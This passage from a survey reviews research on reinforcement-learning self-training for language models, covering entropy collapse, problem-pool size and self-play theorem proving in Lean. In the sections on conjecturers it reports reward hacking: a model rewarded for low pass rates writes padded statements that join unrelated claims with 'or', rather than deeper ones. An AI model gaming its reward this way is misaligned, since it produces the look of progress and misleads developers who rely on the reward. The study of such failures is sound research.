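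Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts per circuit. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

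However, these problems were hard only because the original models lacked the space to write out all the steps, each of which they already knew. The experiments show that RLVR can assemble known steps into a new procedure, but a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that the model doesn't have. Even in the string task, the model reliably developed the shortcuts only if its original training data had contained several shortening steps in a row.

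A test on ordinary mathematics was less encouraging. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained with standard RLVR on problems from DAPO-17k. Pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points across the models and three mathematics tests.

The two 2026 results can both be right. In the string task, the model could solve 60 percent of the training problems from the start, and practicing on them taught it exactly the skills it needed for the rest. Competition problems require more varied skills, and the model may never encounter one it needs. If so, adding hard problems to the pool helps only when the model can solve them by combining skills it already has.

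### Hints and solutions from a teacher

Developers can make a model more likely to solve a problem it has never solved by giving it part of the solution. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.25. Its pass rate is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, and the first success takes about 1,000 rollouts on average. If the prompt contains the first three steps, the pass rate is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the first success takes 16 on average.

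Methods such as QuestA and POPE use partial solutions in this way. They need written solutions as well as answer keys, so the problems take more work to prepare. The model must also learn to solve problems without the partial solutions. In the example, it practises only the last two steps, so it will solve the whole problem only if it improves at the first three some other way, perhaps by imitating them or by practising similar steps in other problems.

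Cai and colleagues used complete solutions from a stronger model, the teacher, but only a few of them. The method repeats three stages:

1. The model attempts every problem up to 256 times, with three random seeds. The average number of attempts before its first success is the measure of difficulty.
2. The teacher writes solutions to 20 problems. Ten of them took the model just over 32 attempts, and ten lie just beyond its limit of 256. The model then trains on these solutions by ordinary fine-tuning.
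3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful, but easy enough to give some successes.

After three rounds, or about 60 teacher solutions, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models and 10.3 points higher than after standard RLVR. Single-attempt accuracy also rose for every model.

The gain is large for so few solutions, and it fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions raises the whole pass@*k* curve. It also suggests that standard RLVR left much of the pool unused. But the comparison changes the choice of problems and the training schedule along with the teacher's solutions, so the solutions may not account for the whole gain. A loop that depends on a stronger teacher also can't explain how the strongest models would improve.

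Using more rollouts doesn't require a teacher, but larger groups don't reduce the compute needed to find a first success. If larger groups help, it must be for another reason.

### Entropy collapse

A model can also stall because its attempts become too similar. Its entropy is 0.69 when it is choosing between two equally likely next tokens and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. If average entropy falls close to zero, eight rollouts on the same problem are nearly identical and seldom contain a new approach.

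Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed entropy in runs with 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 76 percent of the improvement and 73 percent of the loss of entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, both figures had passed 93 percent. A simple formula linked test accuracy *R* to entropy *H*:

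*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*.

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data, but hardly at all on which of the algorithms tested by Cui and colleagues is used. Since exp(0) = 1, accuracy cannot rise above *b* − *a*, its value when entropy reaches zero. For small *H*, exp(*H*) is about 1 + *H*, so a run whose entropy has dropped to 0.05 can gain only about 0.05*a* more. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of several runs and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

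The training program discarded groups of rollouts that all succeeded or all failed, so every update used problems that still gave a training signal. The runs levelled off anyway. A complete lack of informative problems therefore cannot explain the plateau, though the model may have had little left to learn from those that remained.

Entropy falls when training strengthens choices that the model already prefers. Under one idealized update rule, the change in entropy is approximately

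−η Cov(log π, *A*),

where η is the step size, π the probability of a token and *A* its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, as they did throughout the run that Cui and colleagues measured. Rewarding an unlikely token has the opposite effect and raises entropy.

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, but it is difficult to tune. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a weight of 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) found that the bonus often made models trained on very little data write incoherent text.

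Cui and colleagues instead restrained the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. The better of their two methods, KL-Cov, penalizes large changes to the probabilities of those tokens. It raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The pool of problems was the same with and without KL-Cov, so the larger model could have learned more from it than it did before reaching a plateau under plain GRPO.

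In a later comparison, however, the same method did not improve single-attempt accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k with GRPO and a range of countermeasures. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for runs with four parameter updates per batch of rollouts.

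| Method | One attempt (%) | At least one success in 64 (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.4 | 68.4 | – |
| Plain GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 0.02 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 44.0 | 73.8 | 0.54 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 74.4 | 0.20 |
| Clip-Cov (Cui and colleagues' other method) | 45.0 | 75.8 | 0.21 |
| Entropy bonus that adjusts itself | 45.4 | 73.8 | 0.31 |
| Smaller weight on successful rollouts when entropy is low | 45.7 | 73.2 | 0.19 |

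The clipping limit caps how much GRPO can raise a token's probability in response to one batch. A higher limit lets rare tokens in successful solutions gain more. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason raising the limit partly counteracts entropy collapse.

With one attempt, the best countermeasure beat plain GRPO by only 0.7 points. With 64 attempts, all five beat it by about 2 to 4.5 points. Preserving entropy seems to keep more problems solvable without making the model much more reliable. The result for the self-adjusting bonus also doesn't fit the formula. The model ended with much more entropy than under plain GRPO, so with *a* and *b* fixed it should have scored lower, but it scored slightly higher. The formula describes runs without any intervention on entropy, and Cui and colleagues warn that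 it may not be universal.

All the trained models in the table also did better than the untrained one with 64 attempts. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose curves sometimes crossed only at hundreds of attempts, but it shows that the loss of breadth depends on how developers train the model. With one update per batch instead of four, plain GRPO reached 74.4 percent. Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explained the crossing. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@*k* improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

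*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) supports the view that the collapse mainly affects reliability. It compared versions of a model that had received different amounts of fine-tuning before GRPO. Their pass@64 differed by only 3.5 points at the start, but low entropy made some much less likely to sample correct solutions.

Too much entropy can make the reward collapse during training. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) filtered out updates that raised or lowered entropy too much. Loosening the limit on increases made the reward collapse after about 700 steps. Tightening the limit on decreases also let entropy grow, and made the reward collapse after about 150 steps.

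Entropy collapse and a shrinking pool are hard to tell apart because each can cause the other. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance is higher on easy problems, so a model loses entropy faster on a pool that has become easy. Low entropy can also make problems look exhausted. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time because it picks at random between a method that works and one that doesn't. Once it settles on either method, its rollouts all succeed or all fail. The problem then gives no training signal, and a developer who counts mixed groups would conclude that the pool had shrunk.

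### Training on one problem or a few hundred

If the supply of problems were the main limit, shrinking the pool should clearly hurt performance. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its score on MATH500 improved, and kept improving after the model had mastered the problem. Taken at face value, this suggests that RLVR needs almost no problems.

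According to Hiss and colleagues, most of the gain came from format correction. A model without instruction tuning may work out an answer but not present it in the form the checker expects. If it reasons correctly on 70 percent of problems but formats only half of those answers correctly, it scores 35 percent. Learning the format, which one problem is enough to teach, would double its score without making it any better at mathematics. Yue and colleagues also noticed that untrained models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples.

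Jin and colleagues reduced the number of problems less drastically. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on subsets of DAPO-17k, with identical settings and one update per batch. Some subsets were random, and others came from a few clusters of similar problems to make them less varied.

| Training pool | One attempt (%) | At least one success in 64 (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
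| About 17,000 (all) | 44.1 | 74.4 | 0.12 |
| 5,031 at random | 43.3 | 74.8 | 0.10 |
| 1,246 at random | 44.1 | 75.1 | 0.09 |
| 616 at random | 41.2 | 71.8 | 0.03 |
| 616 similar problems | 45.1 | 69.6 | 0.02 |

Shrinking the pool to about 1,200 problems made almost no difference. At 616, entropy and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts both fell sharply. The single-attempt scores are harder to interpret because the 616 similar problems gave the best result in the table and the 616 random ones gave the worst, so the choice of problems, or chance, mattered more than their number.

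This agrees with the results on repeated problems in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Neither study shows that new problems would not help a stalled model. Jin and colleagues started with an untrained model, which scored 20.4 percent, and some of the gain to about 44 percent may have come from formatting. They also reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the 2025 AIME. If a small pool stopped helping only after the model had peaked, that measure would not show it. The runs may also have reached their best checkpoints after different amounts of training, so the comparison is not strictly at fixed compute.

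### Fresh problems or better exploration

Developers could separate the two causes by training four copies of a stalled model. Two would keep the same training method, one on the old pool and one on fresh problems, which is the control that the early loops lacked. The other two would use a method that explores more widely, again with one on the old pool and one on fresh problems. If the supply of problems is the limit, fresh problems should restart the improvement, and wider exploration on the old pool should not. If exploration is the limit, exploring more widely should restart it, while a copy given only fresh problems should stall much as the model did on the old ones.

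Fresh problems can raise entropy, as Jin and colleagues' runs with smaller pools suggest. The experiment would therefore need to hold the entropy of the copy with only fresh problems at the stalled model's level. Otherwise, an improvement could come from either the fresh problems or the higher entropy.

Kim and colleagues' run with fresh problems covers the first half of this test, though they did not control entropy. Liu and colleagues came close to running the second half, which changes exploration. They continued training the ProRL model that had stalled after 3,000 steps, once with 16 rollouts per problem, as before, and once with 512.

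| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the stalled model) | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Two of the three scores peaked early and then fell with 16 rollouts, while all three kept rising with 512, to 1.3 to 2.2 points above the stalled model. In a separate comparison over more than 10,000 test results at equal compute, the advantage of 512 rollouts was only 0.33 points, though it was too consistent to be chance.

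Liu and colleagues explain the advantage by how training affects correct answers that the model does not sample. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of some correct answers can lower the probability of others missing from the group. The size of this effect depends on the squared probabilities of the missing answers. An answer with probability *p* contributes *p*²(1 − *p*)^*N* on average, because (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that all *N* samples miss it. For *p* = 0.05, that chance is 44 percent with 16 samples and practically zero with 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000 options, small groups made some correct answers less likely, while very large groups made none less likely. This effect could explain some of the solutions that models lose during RLVR, though choosing one option is much simpler than writing a long solution.

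The stalled model still had informative problems. With 16 rollouts per problem, 41 percent of the samples came from groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and with 512 the figure was 62 percent. The model may have solved many of those problems almost always or almost never, but it could still learn something from them with larger groups. This is evidence against a simple shortage of problems as the cause of the plateau.

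The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rollouts. The runs with 512 rollouts also used 128 problems per step instead of 512, had a higher learning rate, and generated samples about twice as fast on the same hardware. No run used fresh problems, which might have produced a larger gain than 1 or 2 points.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on a fixed set of problems from their string task. Filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The model trained with filtered fine-tuning had tried plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid steps that happened to appear in solutions with the right final letter, and it learned to copy them along with the rest of the solution. GRPO also trains on failed attempts, so it discouraged steps that were more common in them. The plateau here came from the training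 method, and new problems of the same kind would probably not have removed it. Methods that retrain in rounds, such as STaR and ReST-EM, used the same kind of filtering, so some of their plateaus may have had this cause too.

Jin and colleagues varied the pool and the method in separate experiments with a single model. Single-attempt accuracy varied by about one point among pools of at least 1,246 problems, and the best entropy countermeasure added less than that. But every run began with the untrained model, which needed only a thousand problems and ordinary exploration to get most of the available gain. A model that has already stalled could respond quite differently to either change.

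## Theorem proving with a proof checker

In ordinary mathematics, wrong answer keys, lucky guesses and a shortage of problems can each stall a self-training loop, and these causes are hard to tell apart in experiments. Formal theorem proving removes the first two because Lean checks the whole proof rather than comparing a final answer with an answer key.

A proof checker also makes new problems much easier to produce. A loop can't use a new word problem until someone works out its answer, but a new Lean statement needs only correct syntax, because Lean can check any attempted proof. A short program could write millions of statements, but most would be trivial, false or far too hard for the model, so informative statements are scarce.

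False statements do less harm than wrong answer keys. They waste attempts and make the pool look harder than it is, but they can't lead to a wrong proof being rewarded, because Lean rejects every attempt to prove them.

### Nine rounds on Lean's library

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) alternated between searching for proofs and training on them, a method called expert iteration. They used about 25,000 statements from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics. Their 774-million-parameter model built proofs one step at a time with a tree search. In each round, the model searched once for a proof of every statement. They then fine-tuned the base model on all the proofs found so far and used the resulting model in the next round.

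Over nine rounds, the share of statements proved rose from 67.8 to 76.0 percent. On separate library statements, success in a single search rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. This second gain was roughly logarithmic in the number of rounds, so each doubling, whether from 1 to 2 or from 9 to 18, would add about 2 points.

The roughly 6,000 statements the model had not proved were all provable, because every theorem in Mathlib comes with a human proof. Polu and colleagues had included those human proofs in the training data, but the model still could not prove the remaining statements with one search per round.

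A model can learn to prove hard statements by first proving easier ones, if the difficulty rises gradually. To test this, Polu and colleagues wrote a program that builds inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The program produced 5,600 statements at seven depths of combination, and the team supplied proofs only for a separate set of 100 easy statements. With retraining between rounds, the model proved 6 of the 800 deepest statements, while repeated searching without retraining proved none. Six proofs are not many, but they show that retraining let the model solve problems that the original model could not.

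The loop did less well on 327 textbook and competition exercises that Polu and colleagues translated into Lean by hand. The model proved only 100 of them, even with eight searches per exercise in every round. The researchers thought the set had too few statements of intermediate difficulty. Even so, adding the exercises and inequalities to the library statements raised single-search success on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 31.3 to 33.6 percent.

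A program that plays a game such as Go against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. Polu and colleagues pointed out that a theorem prover facing a statement that is too hard has no obvious way to produce easier ones that lead up to it. They suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating suitable sets of statements. Later projects have tried to generate such sets by translating existing problems and by having a model write new ones.

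### Eighty million translated statements

The largest published translation effort was for AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. There are far more statements than problems partly because the team kept many different translations of each problem.

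The translations were often wrong. On a test set of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator's first attempt was correct 60 percent of the time. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslations because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. If a translation left out a condition and made the statement false, a proof of the statement's negation was a valid training example.

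A program called the matchmaker chose which statements AlphaProof worked on. It gave high priority to new statements and those with mixed results in recent attempts, and low priority to those AlphaProof had proved many times in a row or consistently failed on. It also allowed a longer search after each failure. Relying on past results avoids much of the extra sampling that dynamic sampling needs.

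By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of the 80 million statements in its pool, so even a pool this large can nearly run out. Its results on separate benchmarks rose throughout training. The translation used to make the pool took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with about 80,000 for the reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding conjectures that are barely provable

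Translation depends on a supply of human problems. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, tried to do without new ones by having a single model play two roles, a conjecturer that writes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. STP stands for Self-play Theorem Prover, and each round has four steps:

1. The conjecturer sees a statement that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It writes a related statement.
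2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each statement in the original pool that it hasn't yet proved. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so conjectures take up at most half of the attempts.
3. The proof checker marks the attempts, and the prover trains on the correct ones.
4. The conjecturer trains on those of its conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must use the lemma from the first step, and further filters favour elegant and varied conjectures.

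In one example, the original statement was 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² for *x* between 0 and 1. From this, the conjecturer generated (1 + *x*)^(2*n*) ≥ 1 + *x*^*n* for every whole number *n* ≥ 1. This is harder, but it can also be proved by expanding the power and using the fact that *x* is not negative. Once the prover's pass rate on such statements rises above a quarter, the conjecturer no longer trains on them, so it has to write harder ones.

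Dong and Ma's clearest evidence that expert iteration had run short of usable statements comes from a run in Isabelle, another language for formal proofs. A model that had proved 11.4 percent of its pool made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 statements, and 131 of those attempts were correct, or about one in 19,000. With so few new proofs, further training had almost no effect. At the same point, the prover succeeded on at least 47 percent of the conjectures.

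The conjectures also helped with the original pool. Starting from the same model and with the same number of attempts per round, self-play proved more of the original statements than expert iteration, although it spent up to half of its attempts on conjectures. This comparison is close to the control that the early loops lacked. The result suggests that the model had stalled because it lacked problems it could learn from, and that it could write such problems itself.

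Dong and Ma ran 48 rounds of self-play in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. The model proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of statements translated from ordinary mathematics. The previous best was 13.2 percent. That result came from a different system, so self-play may not account for the whole difference, but Dong and Ma's own expert iteration runs also did worse than self-play.

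As in rStar-Math, many of the unsolved problems were faulty. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the translation left out an assumption. From this they estimated that between 38.7 and 68.5 percent of the collection is provable, so STP had already proved roughly two fifths to three quarters of the provable statements.

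The benefit carried over to some kinds of mathematics better than others. With 128 attempts per problem, a version of STP trained only on LeanWorkbook proved 57.2 percent of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 51.6 percent for a version of the same starting model that that model's developers had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On ProofNet, a set of college-level problems, STP scored 18.0 percent and the other version 18.2 percent. This may be because STP's conjectures were variations on problems from its pool, so they contained little college mathematics.

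*Propose, Solve, Verify* reports that self-play with exact checking also brings gains in programming. A model writes the problems, and a formal verifier checks the solutions, catching errors that unit tests miss.

### Harder statements that teach nothing

A conjecturer rewarded for low pass rates can learn to write statements that are hard for uninteresting reasons. Suppose a statement joins four unrelated claims with "or", and only one of them is true. Even if the true claim is trivial, a prover that picks one claim at random and tries to prove it will succeed only a quarter of the time, which is within STP's target range. Adding more false claims lowers the pass rate further.

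Dong and Ma's conjectures already showed some weaknesses. One that they selected themselves was that the remainder on dividing *x*^*n* − 1 by *x* − 1 is at most 1, which is true, but the remainder is always 0. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics, even when they were based on diverse statements.

Minimo, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024), had the same problem as STP. It learns from the axioms alone and, like STP, seeks conjectures that are hard but provable. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), its conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

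### Conjectures aimed at unsolved problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this degradation explains why self-play levels off in long runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, keeps the conjecturer focused on a fixed set of target problems. They wanted to know how many of these problems a model could solve with a large amount of computation.

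They built the set from a collection of machine-translated Lean statements, using two existing provers to remove the easy ones. They also removed statements whose negation one of the provers could prove. From the rest they drew 5,000 at random, then dropped those a language model judged unprovable. This left 3,323 targets, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, serve as solver, conjecturer and guide. In each round, the conjecturer writes one simpler, related statement for each target that the solver has never solved. (STP's conjecturer works from solved problems instead.) The solver then makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement.

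The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is zero if the solver never proves the new statement, or if the statement is among the easiest 30 percent of the batch. Otherwise it is the share of the solver's attempts that fail. The second score comes from the guide, which rates the statement without trying to prove it. The guide gives up to five points for relevance to the target, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the guide's score to zero.

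For example, if the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, the first score is 0.75. If the guide gives the statement four points for relevance and full marks for simplicity, the second score is 7, and the reward is 5.25. A statement that joins many unrelated claims with "or" gets no reward, however well its difficulty suits the solver.

### The baselines and the fitted curve

Bailey and colleagues compared Self-Guided Self-Play with three kinds of reinforcement learning on the targets alone, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The first, CISPO, scores each attempt against its group, as GRPO does. It performed worst because its entropy collapsed. The second, a form of expert iteration, stopped attempting a target once the model had solved it 16 times. It did better but stalled when it had almost no newly solved targets left to learn from. The third did best. It trained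 only on correct proofs of problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play trains its solver the same way, so comparing the two shows what the extra statements add.

Their main measure is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the model has solved at least once at any time during training. To estimate where each run would end up, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

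*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R* is the solve rate after the model has generated *C* outputs, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The curve is halfway from *R*₀ to *A* when *C* equals *C*ₘ, and *B* sets how quickly it approaches *A*. If *B* is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as many outputs as reaching half of it.

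Self-Guided Self-Play had a fitted asymptote of 67.1 percent, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7 percent higher than the best baseline's. It passed the baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds, so that finding doesn't depend on extrapolating the self-play run. It also overtook STP after about one million outputs.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a far larger model from the same family, solved with four attempts per target. Bailey and colleagues use the larger model's result as a reference point. The comparison doesn't show that the smaller model had become the better prover, because by then it had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on the successes.

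The best baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the targets in four million outputs. Self-play solved about 130 of these, almost 10 percent, in eight million. The comparison favours self-play because it had twice as many outputs and because these problems were chosen for the baseline's failure to solve them. A second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few by luck. However, self-play made steady progress on them from the start of its run, so the extra outputs are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

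The new statements also seemed to prepare the solver for the targets. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets it solved and found that, as it got closer to solving each one, it trained on more of the statements written for that target. This would happen if the statements helped, but also if the solver was improving at that kind of mathematics for some other reason, since it would then find both the statements and the target easier.

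### What happens without each part

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Conjecturer sees targets | Conjecturer keeps training | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Asymptote of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Asymptote of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no guide, better than the baseline |
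| No targets shown | No | Yes | No | No better than the baseline |

Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets made the largest difference. Without them, it still produced many statements of suitable difficulty for the solver, but training on these did not help to solve any more targets. Counting such informative problems can therefore overstate the supply of useful ones.

In the version with a frozen conjecturer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of statement the conjecturer wrote, and the number it could learn from fell over time. New problems don't keep a solver improving for long if their difficulty stays the same, as Strozzi's experiment also suggested.

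Without the guide, the conjecturer exploited the loophole of joining alternative claims with "or" in a statement's conclusion. The share of its statements with such conclusions rose to over 80 percent, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had far more statements to train on than in the full method but solved fewer targets.

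The guide raised the asymptote by only 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data from their main run, the asymptote varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. Leaving out the last 30 percent of the run lowered the asymptote by 1.6 percent, as much as removing the guide did. These checks also don't measure how much the result would vary if the whole run were repeated. The full method's lead over the version without a guide throughout training is better evidence that the guide helps.

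The guide also relied on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the conjecturer's statements, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they saw. Those flaws included long conclusions with many alternatives, so it is unsurprising that the finished guide prevented them. In a longer run or another field, a conjecturer might find a different loophole that the instructions don't cover. The guide did not learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect it would need to for the hardest problems.

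The model was also trained on the same 3,323 problems used to evaluate it, so the solve rate doesn't show whether it got better at proving other theorems. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants proofs of those particular statements, because Lean has checked each proof. The highest possible solve rate is also unclear, because some of the unsolved statements may be false despite the filtering.

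### Variants of a single hard theorem

AlphaProof uses the same idea on one problem at a time. If a long search fails to prove a theorem, a language model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Its prompt includes examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. The model then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 cycles, producing hundreds of thousands of statements for each theorem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the theorem and its variants until it proves the theorem or its compute budget runs out.

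Hubert and colleagues tested this on past Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

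Training on variants raised the solve rates by about 15 points over the longer search, but it used a thousand times as much computation. Lengthening the search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, had already added between 10 and 12 points. If search had kept improving at that rate, another thousandfold increase would have raised its solve rates to about 56 percent on the Olympiad problems and 53 percent on the Putnam problems. The returns might well have flattened before then, but Hubert and colleagues don't report a search that long, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the variants.

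At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after two to three days of training on variants of each problem. It failed on the two combinatorics problems. On the past Olympiad problems, it eventually solved 75.7 percent in number theory but only 20.3 percent in combinatorics. The translator had also been weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to learn from there, though combinatorics could also just be harder for it.

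The model that writes AlphaProof's variants does not learn from the results, and neither does the one in Bailey and colleagues' frozen version. That may matter less for AlphaProof, which trains on the variants for only a few days, than in a much longer run, where the solver has more time to improve until the variants are too easy.

### Conditions for exponential growth

Chen and Li asked under what conditions self-play could keep expanding what a model can prove. They treat all theorems as points in a network and connect pairs that are about equally hard for the prover. The conjecturer moves from a known theorem to one of its neighbours, chosen at random. Their result rests on five assumptions:

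1. The loop starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training on enough of these theorems and proofs produces a prover that succeeds with probability at least *p* on all but a small fraction ε of theorems from the same source.
3. For any prover that training could produce, the success rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by at most *p*/2.
4. The conjecturer can list all the neighbours of any theorem.
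5. The network is infinite, each theorem has a finite number of neighbours, and every finite group of theorems has many connections to theorems outside it. Counting the connections of each theorem in the group, at least a fraction 1/κ lead outside.

If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability *p*, the third assumption guarantees a success rate of at least *p*/2 on each of its neighbours. The prover should then find a proof of each neighbour in a modest number of attempts. The loop trains a new prover on these proofs, which restores the success rate to *p*, and moves on to the next set of neighbours.

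Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the model can prove after *t* rounds is then, with high probability, at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2*t*).

The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε, the fraction of theorems on which training fails, is less than 1/(2κ²). If at least half of the connections from any group lead outside it, κ is 2, and training must fail on less than 12.5 percent of theorems. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the guaranteed number grows by about 18 percent per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If only a tenth of the connections lead outside, κ is 10, and the limit falls to 0.5 percent.

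The fifth assumption rules out networks where the conjecturer can reach only a few new theorems. If each theorem in a long chain is connected only to the one before and the one after, a stretch of 1,000 theorems has just two connections leading out of it. The number of provable theorems in such a chain can still grow, but not exponentially.

Current systems only partly meet these conditions. The first is easy to meet because libraries such as Mathlib supply thousands of theorems with proofs. The second must hold in every round for a model of fixed size, however many theorems it has already learned, but models trained in loops sometimes lose the ability to solve problems they solved before. The third is doubtful because a small change to a theorem can make it much harder to prove. Real conjecturers don't fully meet the fourth because they write some false or malformed statements. At the start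 of Bailey and colleagues' run, only about half of the conjecturer's outputs were in the right format.

There are infinitely many theorems, but a model could satisfy the fifth assumption by proving endless trivial variations, such as ever longer sums. The number of theorems it can prove could therefore grow exponentially while its performance on the problems people care about plateaus. Something similar happened in Bailey and colleagues' run without targets, where the model kept finding new statements to prove but solved no more targets than the baseline.

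Counting the theorems a prover knows doesn't show how varied they are, so Chen and Li propose counting all the theorems within a few steps of one it can prove. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two areas has more theorems within those few steps than the one whose theorems are all close together. Their improved conjecturer learns which theorems are similar and uses this to choose neighbours that it estimates will lead to different parts of the network. Unlike Bailey and colleagues' guide, it needs no target problems or written description of a good statement.

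Another way to avoid trivial theorems is to keep those that help prove others. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and picking out useful theorems, which it can use as lemmas in later searches. The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some benchmark problems written by people.

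## Problems the model writes without checked answers

Most questions in ordinary language have no checker like Lean, so a model that invents them also needs a source of answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from a vote among the model's own attempts. Its loop starts without any problems or answer keys, and only compute limits how many questions it can write.

### How R-Zero trains two models in turn

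R-Zero starts with two copies of the same language model. One becomes the questioner and the other the solver, and each round has four steps:

1. The questioner writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the question's pseudo-label.
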